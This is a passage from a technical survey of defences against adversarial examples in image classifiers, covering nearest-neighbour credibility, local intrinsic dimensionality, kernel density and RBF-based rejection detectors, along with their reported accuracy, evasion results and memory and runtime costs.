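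Credibility also fell on unfamiliar images that nobody had attacked. The MNIST detector gave pictures of letters an average credibility of 6%, while the network's own top probability averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. The SVHN detector gave CIFAR-10 photographs a credibility of 15%, compared with a top probability of 52%.

The neighbours are real training images, so people can also inspect them to see why the network chose a label. Papernot and McDaniel did this with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used ImageNet network labels "basketball". The nearest training examples with that label showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players, which suggests that the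 ball had influenced the original label.

They also tested an informed attacker, who changes an image until its first-layer activations resemble those of a similar image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN digits with a limit of 0.1. Many of the successful images looked ambiguous to people or had visibly turned into the new digit. But the attack imitated only one image at one layer. Sitawarin and Wagner later targeted neighbours at every layer and did far better with a smaller limit.

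### Measuring how quickly neighbours accumulate

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the data lie along a line, doubling the distance takes in about twice as many points. If they fill a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and if they fill a solid block, eight times. With n₁ points within distance r₁ and n₂ within r₂, the dimension is

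m = ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

If 10 points lie within a distance of 1 from an input and 40 lie within a distance of 2, the estimated local dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, the same as for points spread evenly over a flat sheet.

The formal definition replaces the two counts with F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r, and lets r shrink towards zero:

LID = limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r → 0

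If F(r) = c·rᵐ, then F′(r) = c·m·rᵐ⁻¹ and the ratio r·F′(r)/F(r) is exactly m. Real data don't follow an exact power law, so the ratio is usually not a whole number.

In practice Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours, in order from nearest to farthest. Suppose that F does grow as rᵐ out to the farthest neighbour. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on m, each distance then adds ln m + (m − 1) · ln(rᵢ/r_k) to the logarithm of the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed distances are for a given m. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the value of m that makes the distances most probable:

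LID estimate = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹

If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of their ratios to the farthest distance are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. These average −0.59, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 1.7. If the neighbours are instead at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the average distance is still 2.5, but the logarithms average −0.117 and the estimate is about 8.5. A high estimate means that few neighbours are close and many are farther away at nearly the same distance. The estimate depends only on the ratios, so neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14 also give about 8.5.

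Ma and colleagues use a similar case to argue against density scores, such as the kernel density used in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They plot a normal point and an adversarial one that each have 50 neighbours nearby, a mean neighbour distance of 0.19, and a kernel density of 0.92. The estimated dimension, however, is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one. They constructed the example to show that two such points can match on all three measures, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens with real images.

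They expect attacked images to score high because an attack can change every pixel independently, so it can move an image off the surface of natural images in any of a very large number of directions. The image's neighbours then come from several parts of that surface, such as those containing cats and dogs, and together they spread over more dimensions than cats or dogs alone.

### From dimension estimates to a detector

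Searching the whole training set for neighbours would be slow, so Ma and colleagues compare each input with a random batch of 100 clean images and use the nearest 20, or 30 on SVHN. They compute one estimate at every stage of the network, including steps such as pooling. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 stages, so each image gets a list of 26 numbers. They then train a logistic regression to recognise the lists that come from attacked images. The training set contains clean images, attacked copies, and copies with random noise of the same size as the attack, with the noisy copies labelled as clean.

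The neighbourhoods in this procedure aren't very local. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten cats, so even a clean cat image's 20 nearest neighbours must include roughly ten images of other things. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that the logistic regression compensates for this. Batches of 1,000 gave better detection. The estimates are therefore better treated as features that help separate the two groups than as accurate measurements of dimension.

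The table gives the area under the ROC curve when the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. The last column gives CIFAR-10 results for a detector that combines kernel density with the network's uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 96.89% | 97.61% | 82.38% | 70.40% |
| Iterative, stops at first error | 99.60% | 87.55% | 82.51% | 81.33% |
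| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 99.83% | 99.72% | 99.78% | 98.90% |
| Saliency map (changes a few pixels) | 92.24% | 95.07% | 95.87% | 88.91% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.24% | 97.60% | 98.94% | 93.77% |

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues could tell attacked images from clean ones by the estimates at the last, fully connected layers, especially at the output, but not by those at the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network.

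When trained only on fast gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector reached areas under the curve between 82.30% and 93.32% on the other four attacks. The loss was real but limited on some attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner, where the area fell from 98.94% to 93.32%. A detector based only on network uncertainty and trained the same way fell to 2.65% on the fixed-length iterative attack.

The test images also somewhat favoured the detector. Ma and colleagues discarded every image that the network misclassified before any attack, and their CIFAR-10 network classified only 84.56% of images correctly. The discarded images are probably among the most unusual, so the detector would probably reject a larger share of clean images in real use than it did in the test.

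Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that an attacker unaware of the detector could defeat it by changing one setting. That setting is the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. Ma and colleagues used κ = 0, where any margin is enough. The detector caught 89% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at κ = 0 but only 40% at κ = 40, even though it had trained on the same attack with the same κ. A related attack that favours changing fewer pixels reduced the detection rate to 43% at κ = 0. Training on a mixture of κ values made the detector worse, and it then caught fewer than 45% of attacks of any kind.

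The detector also did poorly on attacks that Lu and colleagues had made against a different network. On MNIST, the strongest of these fooled the target network 98% of the time, and the detector caught 31% of them.

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They added the dimension estimate at one layer to the Carlini-Wagner objective, so that the attack tried to keep the estimate low while changing the label. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images against a detector that used only that layer, and on every image against the full detector. These results look less impressive because Lu and colleagues' attacks passed the detector more than half the time without taking it into account. Ma and colleagues' attack may have failed because it was poorly optimised, and later attacks did get past the detector.

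### When labels and spacing should fail

These detection results are all for attackers unaware of the detector, except for each team's own test of an informed attacker. They also date from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how either detector would perform against the attacks researchers use today.

Checking the labels of an image's nearest neighbours can miss an attack that checking their distances would catch, and vice versa. Suppose an attack moves a cat image's activations into an empty region beyond those of the training dogs. Its nearest neighbours at the later layers are all dogs, so their labels show little sign of an attack. But the dogs are all at nearly the same distance from the image, which gives a high dimension estimate. If the attack instead leaves the image between the cats and the dogs, in a region where clean images also occur, the labels are mixed and credibility is low,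 but the distances may look normal.

For the same reason, the two methods raise false alarms on different clean images. A carelessly written 4 that could be a 9 has neighbours from both classes, so Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is likely to reject it. The hairless cat in a jumper may have only cats as neighbours, which gives it high credibility, but they are all far away, so the dimension estimate is high and can trigger a false alarm. An attacked cat image passes both tests if its activations lie among those of the training dogs at nearly every layer.

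The results on iterative attacks partly fit this account. On SVHN, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gave the right label to only 17.9% of iteratively attacked images, while the dimension detector separated its fixed-length iterative attacks from clean images almost perfectly. The first result measures labelling and the second detection, and the dimension detector had trained on the attack. But the dimension detector missed most high-confidence Carlini-Wagner images, which also lie well past the class boundary. Its logistic regression may have partly learned to recognise traces of one particular attack.

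Deep k-Nearest Neighbors avoids that risk because it uses only the training data and a clean calibration set. The original algorithm uses no adversarial training data, although Yun and colleagues' comparison of detectors lists it as needing some.

One advantage of spacing is that it needs no class labels, so researchers have also applied it to models that do not sort inputs into fixed classes. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses it to look for adversarial prompts to language models, and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures it layer by layer in two speech models.

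In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same dimension estimator, with small random batches, to models that match images with text. They also test the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, which would flag both the cat in empty space and the cat in the jumper. They argue that attacks on these models increase an image's expected distance to a random clean image, and they report reliable detection, including against adaptive attacks. The average distance needs only a threshold, whereas the dimension method still requires training a logistic regression on attacked examples.

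## Scoring an input with kernels centred on training examples

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gives an input's 75th neighbour a full vote and its 76th none, even if the two are almost equally far away. Kernel methods have no such cut-off. Every stored example can count, but its weight fades smoothly with distance. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. For an input with activations z and a stored example with activations p, it is

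k(z, p) = exp(−γ‖z − p‖²)

where ‖z − p‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points and γ sets how fast the similarity fades. The kernel equals 1 when the points coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. Crecchi and colleagues used γ = 0.01 at the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network and γ = 0.001 at two earlier layers. The table gives the kernel's value at three distances.

| | Distance 5 | Distance 10 | Distance 20 |
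|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| γ = 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A training example at a distance of 20 has almost no influence on the score when γ = 0.01, but has two-thirds of its full weight when γ = 0.001.

### Estimating how densely a class surrounds an input

The density detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* applies this kernel at the last hidden layer. If the network gives an input the label t, the detector averages the kernel over all n training examples of class t:

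density(z) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/σ²)

The bandwidth σ serves the same purpose as γ, with γ = 1/σ². Suppose σ is 10 and the network labels an image "dog". The density is then calculated using only the training images of dogs. If there are three, at distances of 5, 10 and 20 from the image, the density is about 0.39. If all three are at a distance of 20, it is about 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects the image.

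The bandwidth σ strongly affects which inputs the detector rejects. If σ is too small, the density is high right next to each training example and close to zero in between, so the detector rejects many new clean images. If σ is too large, the density hardly varies, so attacked images score about as high as clean ones. The paper recommends the value that makes the training data most probable, and notes that a larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth.

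If the network labels an adversarial cat image "dog", the image has a low density when its activations lie far from those of the training dogs. If they lie near those of the training dogs and also near the boundary between the two classes, the density may look normal. The detector's uncertainty score is meant for this case. It measures how much the network's outputs vary over 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off, and they often vary more near the boundary. An adversarial cat image whose activations lie near those of the training dogs but well away from the boundary can pass both checks.

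The two scores catch different attacks. On CIFAR-10, a fixed-length iterative attack lowered the density of 98.8% of images but raised the uncertainty of only 4.0%, because it pushed the images well past the boundary. The fast gradient sign method lowered the density of only 70.1% of images. With both scores combined and all attacks pooled, the area under the ROC curve was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

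Carlini and Wagner found that the density score worked much less well on CIFAR-10. They found the closest adversarial example to each test image, and 80% of these examples had a higher density than the original image. No density threshold can work if attacked images usually score higher than clean ones. In the original paper, a Carlini-Wagner attack had lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The difference may come from the attacks. The original paper used a version that makes large changes to a few pixels, with an average ℓ2 distance of 2.70, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own attacks on unprotected CIFAR-10 networks needed only about 0.2. The two papers also used different networks.

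An attack can raise the density because the detector compares the original image with the training cats and the attacked copy with the training dogs. If the dogs form a tighter cluster than the cats, an image near the edge of the dog cluster can score higher than an ordinary cat image.

On MNIST, the density score detected those of Carlini and Wagner's attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner think it works there because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's activations. They describe it as essentially identical to a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which earlier work had found effective on MNIST. The two methods have a lot in common, but a support vector machine also takes the other classes into account.

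### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples on either side. In its simplest form, the boundary is flat. With an RBF kernel the boundary can curve around clusters, and the machine scores an input as

f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(z, zᵢ) + b

Training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b (the bias). The weight is positive for examples of the machine's class, negative for examples of other classes, and zero for examples well clear of the boundary on the correct side. The examples with non-zero weights are called support vectors. The machine has to keep all of them, which takes a lot of memory and computation when there are thousands. For a problem with ten classes, the designer usually trains ten machines, each of which separates one class from the other nine, and the classifier picks the class whose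 machine gives the highest score.

For example, a "dog" machine might have γ = 0.01, a bias of −0.2 and four support vectors. Two are dogs with a weight of 1 each, and the others are a cat and a truck with a weight of −1 each.

| Input | Distance to each dog | Distance to the cat | Distance to the truck | "Dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 5 | 20 | 20 | 1.32 |
| Typical cat | 20 | 5 | 20 | −0.96 |
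| Ambiguous image | 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.20 |
| Image unlike any training example | 30 | 30 | 30 | −0.20 |

The ambiguous image gets a low score because the dogs' contributions cancel out those of the cat and the truck. The unfamiliar image gets the same score because all four contributions are almost zero. A threshold on this score would therefore reject both the carelessly written 4 that could be a 9 and the hairless cat in a jumper, but the machine can't distinguish the two kinds of image. In nearest-neighbour detectors, the label check and the distance check each tend to catch only one kind.

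An input far from all the support vectors gets a score close to the bias. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) proves that the region with positive scores is limited in size if and only if the bias is negative. With a bias of +0.2, the "dog" machine would accept any input that was far enough from all its training examples. Ordinary training can produce a bias of either sign, so a detector that relies on these scores needs a rejection threshold above the bias of every class.

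If that condition holds, an input far enough from a class's training examples will score below the threshold for that class. Researchers call this compact abating probability. A detector with this property can reject unfamiliar inputs without having been trained on any.

### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

A simpler detector would use the probabilities that the network already produces. The final layer gives each class c a score s_c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

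p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_r)

where the sum runs over all classes r. The probabilities always add up to 1, so softmax can't give every class a low one. The bigger problem is that the final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of activations, which keeps growing as the activations grow. Suppose there are two classes, the final layer has no offsets, and "dog" leads "cat" by 1. The probability of "dog" is then 73%. If all the activations triple, the lead becomes 3 and the probability 95%. If they grow tenfold, the probability is 99.995%, even if no training dog had activations anywhere near that large. An RBF kernel score would have faded to the bias by then.

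*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for whole networks. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one the class scores change at a constant rate. Multiplying an input by a large enough number moves it into a region that extends forever, where the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance and the highest probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes respond identically within a region. Two classes are very unlikely to do so in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to make predictions less confident, doesn't prevent this overconfidence.

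They also proved that, by contrast, an RBF network's softmax probabilities approach an even split far from the training data, because its kernels approach zero there. With ten classes, each probability approaches 10%.

The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an adversarial example is very close to a real image. But its activations can lie far from those of the training images, so the argument about the final layer still applies to them. An attacker who pushes the activations beyond those of the training images of dogs raises the softmax probability of "dog" but lowers the kernel score for "dog".

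### Neural Rejection

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues used this difference to protect iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects a person shows it and names. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network, so it uses a fixed one to turn each picture into 4,096 activations and trains only a small classifier on top. Melis and colleagues replaced this classifier's support vector machines, which had flat boundaries, with ones that use an RBF kernel. If no class scores above zero, the robot refuses to classify the object and can ask the person for help. Later papers call this method Neural Rejection.

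They tested it on pictures of 28 objects, four each of seven kinds such as cups and plates, with attacks that used the gradients of the classifier and the network. The RBF machines lost accuracy about as fast as the flat-boundary ones when they could not reject inputs, but more slowly in most tests when they could. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the kernel with a rejection threshold, since the kernel gave little protection by itself. A stricter threshold improved the results considerably, but it also made the robot reject more ordinary pictures.

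### Why rejection rises and then falls

As the perturbation budget ε grows, the share of attacked images that Neural Rejection rejects first rises and then falls, so larger attacks are not always easier to detect.

Suppose the activations for the training images of cats and dogs form two tight clusters 40 units apart in the last hidden layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, each class's score is a single kernel at the centre of its cluster, with γ = 0.01 and a rejection threshold of 0.3. An attack moves a cat image's activations in a straight line towards the dog cluster.

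| Distance moved | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.00 | Cat |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Rejected |
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.78 | Dog |

If the attacker can change an image only slightly, many attacked images land in the empty space between the clusters, where the detector rejects them. Melis and colleagues call these "blind-spot" adversarial examples. If larger changes are allowed, the attacker can move the image into the dog cluster, where it becomes "indistinguishable" from a real dog. No change to the classifier on top can then separate the two, because it receives nearly the same activations for both. The defender would need activations from a retrained network or from other layers.

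Even very small changes can push an image into the empty space, because the network magnifies them. When Melis and colleagues changed images by an ℓ2 distance of 10 in a random direction, the activations moved by 0.022 on average. An adversarial change of the same size moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

Rejection also depends on how much empty space lies between the classes. If the two clusters in the example were only 20 units apart, an image halfway between them would score 0.37 for both classes, which is above the threshold. The attacked image could then go from "cat" to "dog" without passing through a region where the detector rejects it. Melis and colleagues therefore expect rejection to work best when the gaps between classes are wide.

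Accuracy under attack can also rise at small budgets, partly because a rejection in Sotgiu's tests counts as an error at ε = 0 but as correct at any larger ε. If a detector rejects 10% of clean images, a perturbation too small to change any of its decisions would therefore raise its measured accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Crecchi and colleagues found that, on MNIST, rejection rose again at the largest attack budgets when the attacker didn't know about the detector. The attack kept increasing the undefended network's confidence and eventually pushed the activations beyond the training data of the wrong class.

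### Deep Neural Rejection

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, tried to catch the indistinguishable images by looking at earlier layers, where an attacked image of a cat may still resemble other cat images. Their detector, Deep Neural Rejection, trains a separate set of RBF support vector machines at each of three layers. With ten classes, each layer produces ten scores. Another set of RBF machines combines the 30 scores into one final score per class, to which the usual rejection threshold applies.

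A combiner of this type compares the whole pattern of 30 scores with patterns from training images, so it can detect differences that an average would hide. Suppose an attacked image of a cat scores high for "cat" at the first monitored layer and high for "dog" at the other two. Its average score for "dog" might be high enough to pass. But if clean images of dogs almost never produce this pattern, it is far from the stored patterns, and all the combiner's kernels have values close to zero.

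The combiner needs realistic scores to learn from. A support vector machine tends to give its own training examples clearer scores than it gives new images, so a combiner trained on those would expect the layers to be more reliable than they are. Sotgiu and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called stacked generalisation:

1. They divide the detector's 10,000 training images into three parts.
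2. They train the layer machines on two of the parts and use them to score the third.
3. They repeat this until each part has had its turn, so that every image has scores from machines that never trained on it.
4. They train the combiner on these scores.

The images also came from outside the set used to train the network, for a similar reason. No step uses attacked images. In the later tests, Crecchi and colleagues chose even γ based only on how accurately the machines classified clean training images. The threshold then rejects 10% of clean images.

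Sotgiu and colleagues chose later layers largely to keep the number of activations reasonable, since early layers produce so many. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, for instance, applies 64 filters at 32 by 32 positions, which gives 65,536 activations per image. The table lists the layers that Crecchi and colleagues used when they tested the same detector. Their tests included a third set of images called ImageNet10, with ten ImageNet classes such as chain saws and golf balls.

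| Images | Layers | Activations at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Last three before the output | 1,600, 576 and 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | One late pooling layer, the last convolutional layer and the last hidden layer | 4,096, 2,048 and 512 |
| ImageNet10 | Three near the end of AlexNet | 4,096 each |

Neither paper reports a search for the best layers, so a different choice might detect more attacks. Both use only layers in the later part of the network, where an attacked image's activations may already resemble those of the wrong class.

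### What the extra layers add

Crecchi and colleagues compared the two detectors under a white-box attack in the journal version of their paper. The attacker searched for an image that would score as high as possible for a wrong class, varying the step size to make the attack less likely to get stuck. The budgets are ℓ2 distances. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs with 1,000 test images each, or 500 for ImageNet10. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score of the undefended network if it rejected 10% of images at random.

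| Images | Budget | Undefended network | Neural Rejection | Deep Neural Rejection | Undefended, 10% rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ε = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet10 | ε = 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The extra layers raised accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points over Neural Rejection. On MNIST and ImageNet10, both detectors did far better than random rejection. On CIFAR-10, however, Neural Rejection did slightly worse than random rejection, and Deep Neural Rejection beat random rejection by only about five points while rejecting one in ten ordinary images.

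The budgets for the colour images are also small. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.2 in this test, compared with the usual 0.5. The budget for ImageNet is 1.0, but changing each of the 150,528 numbers in an image of the size used here by the usual 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. The detectors would do worse against larger attacks, since their accuracy falls as attacked images move deeper into the wrong class.

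The figures are also upper limits, because a better attack could only lower them. This matters most for Deep Neural Rejection. Crecchi and colleagues found that attacks on it often got stuck in regions where the detector rejects the image and the gradient is almost zero, which gives the attack little direction for getting out. Their variable step size helped, but some of the detector's lead could still come from images on which a better attack would succeed.

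Neural Rejection's reported accuracy on clean images is 0.984 on MNIST and 0.915 on CIFAR-10, but these figures apparently leave out rejected images. The threshold rejects 10% of clean images, so neither figure could be above 0.90 if rejections counted as errors.

The extra layers can improve accuracy under attack without improving detection. In the 2019 tests on CIFAR-10, Deep Neural Rejection rejected fewer attacked images than Neural Rejection at budgets between 0.1 and 1, but its accuracy under attack was higher because it more often gave the correct label to the images it accepted. Sotgiu and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers help it draw tighter boundaries around the training classes.

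## Where the memory and running time go

On CIFAR-10, the extra layers that make Deep Neural Rejection harder to fool than Neural Rejection also raise the memory for stored examples from 22 MB to 311 MB. The time to process 5,000 images rises from 2.6 to 16.9 seconds, while the undefended network takes 1.2 seconds. Both increases come mainly from measuring the distance from an input's activations to thousands of stored points.

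### Prototypes times layer width

At a layer with d activations, each prototype is a list of d numbers. To compute one RBF kernel, the detector subtracts these numbers from the input's activations, squares the d differences, adds them up and takes an exponential. Doubling the width of the layer therefore doubles both the memory and the arithmetic, and so does doubling the number of prototypes. If a detector keeps nⱼ prototypes at layer j, and that layer has dⱼ activations, then

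stored numbers = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … + nₖdₖ

The detector's memory use is the total number of stored values times the bytes each one takes. For every input, the detector does about three operations on each stored value. A combiner with its own prototypes counts as another layer, whose width is the number of scores it receives (30 for three layers and ten classes).

Crecchi and colleagues report memory figures based on 8 bytes per number, and the formula gives the same figures. On CIFAR-10, Neural Rejection keeps 5,257 prototypes of width 512, which take 5,257 × 512 × 8 bytes, or about 22 MB. The table breaks down the 311 MB that Deep Neural Rejection uses.

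| Component | Prototypes | Width | Memory | Share of prototypes | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pooling layer | 7,198 | 4,096 | 236 MB | 28% | 76% |
| Last convolutional layer | 3,100 | 2,048 | 51 MB | 12% | 16% |
| Last hidden layer | 5,257 | 512 | 22 MB | 21% | 7% |
| Combiner | 10,000 | 30 | 2.4 MB | 39% | 0.8% |

The number of prototypes is a poor guide to memory use. Deep Neural Rejection has about 4.9 times as many prototypes as Neural Rejection but uses 14 times as much memory. The combiner has more prototypes than any layer, but removing all 10,000 of its prototypes would save less than 1% of the memory. Removing half of the pooling layer's prototypes would save 38%.

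The CIFAR-10 network has about 2.6 million weights, going by its published architecture. Neural Rejection stores roughly as many numbers, and Deep Neural Rejection stores about 15 times as many. Using 4 bytes per number instead of 8 would halve the memory but wouldn't reduce the number of distances the detector has to compute.

### Why support vector machines keep so much

The designer of a support vector machine doesn't choose how many training examples it keeps. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved that with an RBF kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the data as the training set grows. If even the best classifier would get 5% of inputs wrong, the machine keeps about a tenth of its training examples, which is 1,000 out of 10,000 or 5,000 out of 50,000.

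The lower limit on the number of support vectors follows from how training works. A standard machine penalises every training example that isn't on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. With enough data, its scores approach +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so the penalty is about 0 for an example whose label matches most of those around it and about 2 for one with the opposite label. If a share R of examples have the opposite label, the average penalty is about 2R. The sizes of the support vectors' weights must add up to at least this average, and no single weight can exceed 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so at least 2Rn examples must have a non-zero weight.

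The theorem applies to two-class problems with very large training sets, under some technical conditions on the data and the training settings. The number of training examples the machine keeps doesn't always grow linearly with the training set. Steinwart shows that when the labels have no noise, a version of the machine without a bias keeps a share of the examples that shrinks towards zero.

With more than two classes, the detector has to store every example that any of its machines uses. Suppose each of ten machines uses 10% of the training data. If these subsets were independent, the detector would store 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the data. In practice the subsets overlap more than that, since the "cat" and "dog" machines are both likely to use an image that could be either animal.

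Crecchi and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that multiclass support vector machines tend to keep nearly the whole training set. They trained each detector on 10,000 images. The CIFAR-10 combiner kept all of them and the MNIST combiner kept 9,152, but the ImageNet10 combiner kept only 1,535. The machines at individual layers kept between 7% and 72%. At the last hidden layer, the machines for MNIST kept 736 examples and those for CIFAR-10 kept 5,257, which fits Steinwart's result that data with more unavoidable errors require more support vectors.

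High dimension, like noise, can increase the number of support vectors. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) shows that if the data have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples, every example becomes a support vector with high probability. For machines with flat boundaries and evenly spread data, n examples require on the order of n log n dimensions, or roughly 92,000 for 10,000 examples. The monitored layers are much narrower than that. Width also doesn't determine how many examples the CIFAR-10 detector keeps, since its layer with 2,048 activations kept fewer than its layer with 512.

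If the support vector machines kept the same shares of a 50,000-image training set, Deep Neural Rejection would need about 1.6 GB on CIFAR-10. *Fast Prediction with SVM Models Containing RBF Kernels* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2014) describes one way to stop memory and running time from growing with the training set. It replaces the sum over support vectors with an approximate formula whose memory and running time grow with the square of the number of input dimensions, so it helps when there are few dimensions and many support vectors. It would take more memory at the pooling layer, which has 4,096 activations. The formula needs about 8.4 million numbers per class there, or 84 million for ten classes, compared with 29 million for the support vectors.

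### Storage for nearest-neighbour detectors

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors keeps every training example. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the three layers in the table, it would have to store 50,000 × (4,096 + 2,048 + 512) numbers, or about 2.7 GB at 8 bytes each, as estimated from the cost model. With only the 10,000 images that Crecchi and colleagues used, it would store about 530 MB. Selecting examples with support vector machines reduces that by a little over 40%.

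The original method would need far more memory, because Papernot and McDaniel record activations at every layer, and the first layers of their networks have tens of thousands. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 65,536 activations and would alone add about 26 GB. Their hashing method shortens the search by measuring distances only to stored examples whose hash codes match the input's. This reduces the arithmetic, but the detector still has to store the activations, as well as the hash tables.

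Whether such a reference set is large depends partly on the size of the classifier. Yun and colleagues calculate that 40,000 stored examples of 1,024 numbers each contain 5 times as many numbers as a RepVGG network has parameters, 24 times as many as a ResNet-110, and 50 times as many as a small MobileNet. For detectors that also link neighbouring examples in a graph, they also count a table with an entry for every pair of examples, which raises the ResNet-110 figure to 948 times. This is a worst case, because a graph with few links doesn't need a full table. In their separate comparison of actual detectors, the graph-based one needed only 4.8 times the ResNet-110's size.

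### Measured running times

Crecchi and colleagues timed the detectors on 5,000 inputs in batches of 256 and averaged ten runs. Running time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The figures below include the network's own time, and the ratios compare each detector with the undefended network.

| Images | Undefended network | Neural Rejection | Deep Neural Rejection | Memory, Neural Rejection | Memory, Deep Neural Rejection |
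|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 557 ms | 667 ms (1.20×) | 5,281 ms (9.48×) | 188 KB | 43 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,214 ms | 2,575 ms (2.12×) | 16,927 ms (13.9×) | 22 MB | 311 MB |
| ImageNet10 | 15,453 ms | 20,543 ms (1.33×) | 73,336 ms (4.75×) | 134 MB | 571 MB |

The ratios for ImageNet10 are low because the undefended network takes much longer there than on CIFAR-10. Deep Neural Rejection still adds 11.6 ms per image on ImageNet10, compared with 3.1 ms on CIFAR-10.

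The cost model predicts memory exactly but time only roughly. On CIFAR-10, Deep Neural Rejection stores 14.4 times as many numbers as Neural Rejection and adds 11.5 times as much running time. On MNIST it stores 227 times as many but adds only 43 times as much time, probably because Neural Rejection has so few prototypes there that fixed overhead, such as moving activations between processors, takes up most of its added time. On ImageNet10 it stores only 4.2 times as many numbers but adds 11.4 times as much time, which the amount of arithmetic can't explain.

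The detectors look slower compared with the network than they need to be, because the two ran on different hardware. The network ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once, while the detectors ran on the computer's main processor (CPU). Deep Neural Rejection took about 13 times as long as the CIFAR-10 network, even though it does less arithmetic. By a rough count from the architecture, it squares about 39 million differences per image, while the network does about 160 million multiplications.

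A GPU could probably close much of this gap. The squared distance between activations z and a prototype p equals ‖z‖² − 2z·p + ‖p‖², so computing the distances from a whole batch of images to all prototypes at a layer is mostly one large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very efficiently. The ratio would also fall on a device with no GPU, because the network would run more slowly. The 13.9× ratio therefore applies to one workstation and is weak evidence of how slow the method has to be.

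Even on the CPU, Deep Neural Rejection handles a CIFAR-10 image in 3.4 ms, and 311 MB is a small part of a server's memory. Sotgiu's claim that high overhead and memory use make detectors of this kind "unusable in real applications" is therefore too strong for servers. It is more convincing for a camera or a small robot that has to run the network and the detector on one cheap chip, or for a nearest-neighbour detector that monitors every layer.

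### Overheads of newer detectors

Detectors can also be slow without storing many examples. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports the time and memory that seven detectors needed per CIFAR-10 image. The Mahalanobis detector stores little more than a centre for each class and a description of how the activations spread, but it took 141 ms per image. MagNet, which uses autoencoders, took 12 ms. Feature squeezing, which checks whether the network's output changes when the image is simplified, took 5 ms. The paper's own detector took 120 ms, and another detector used 11.8 GB of GPU memory. These times are all longer than the 3.4 ms for Deep Neural Rejection, but the networks and test conditions were different, so the figures don't show that Deep Neural Rejection is faster.

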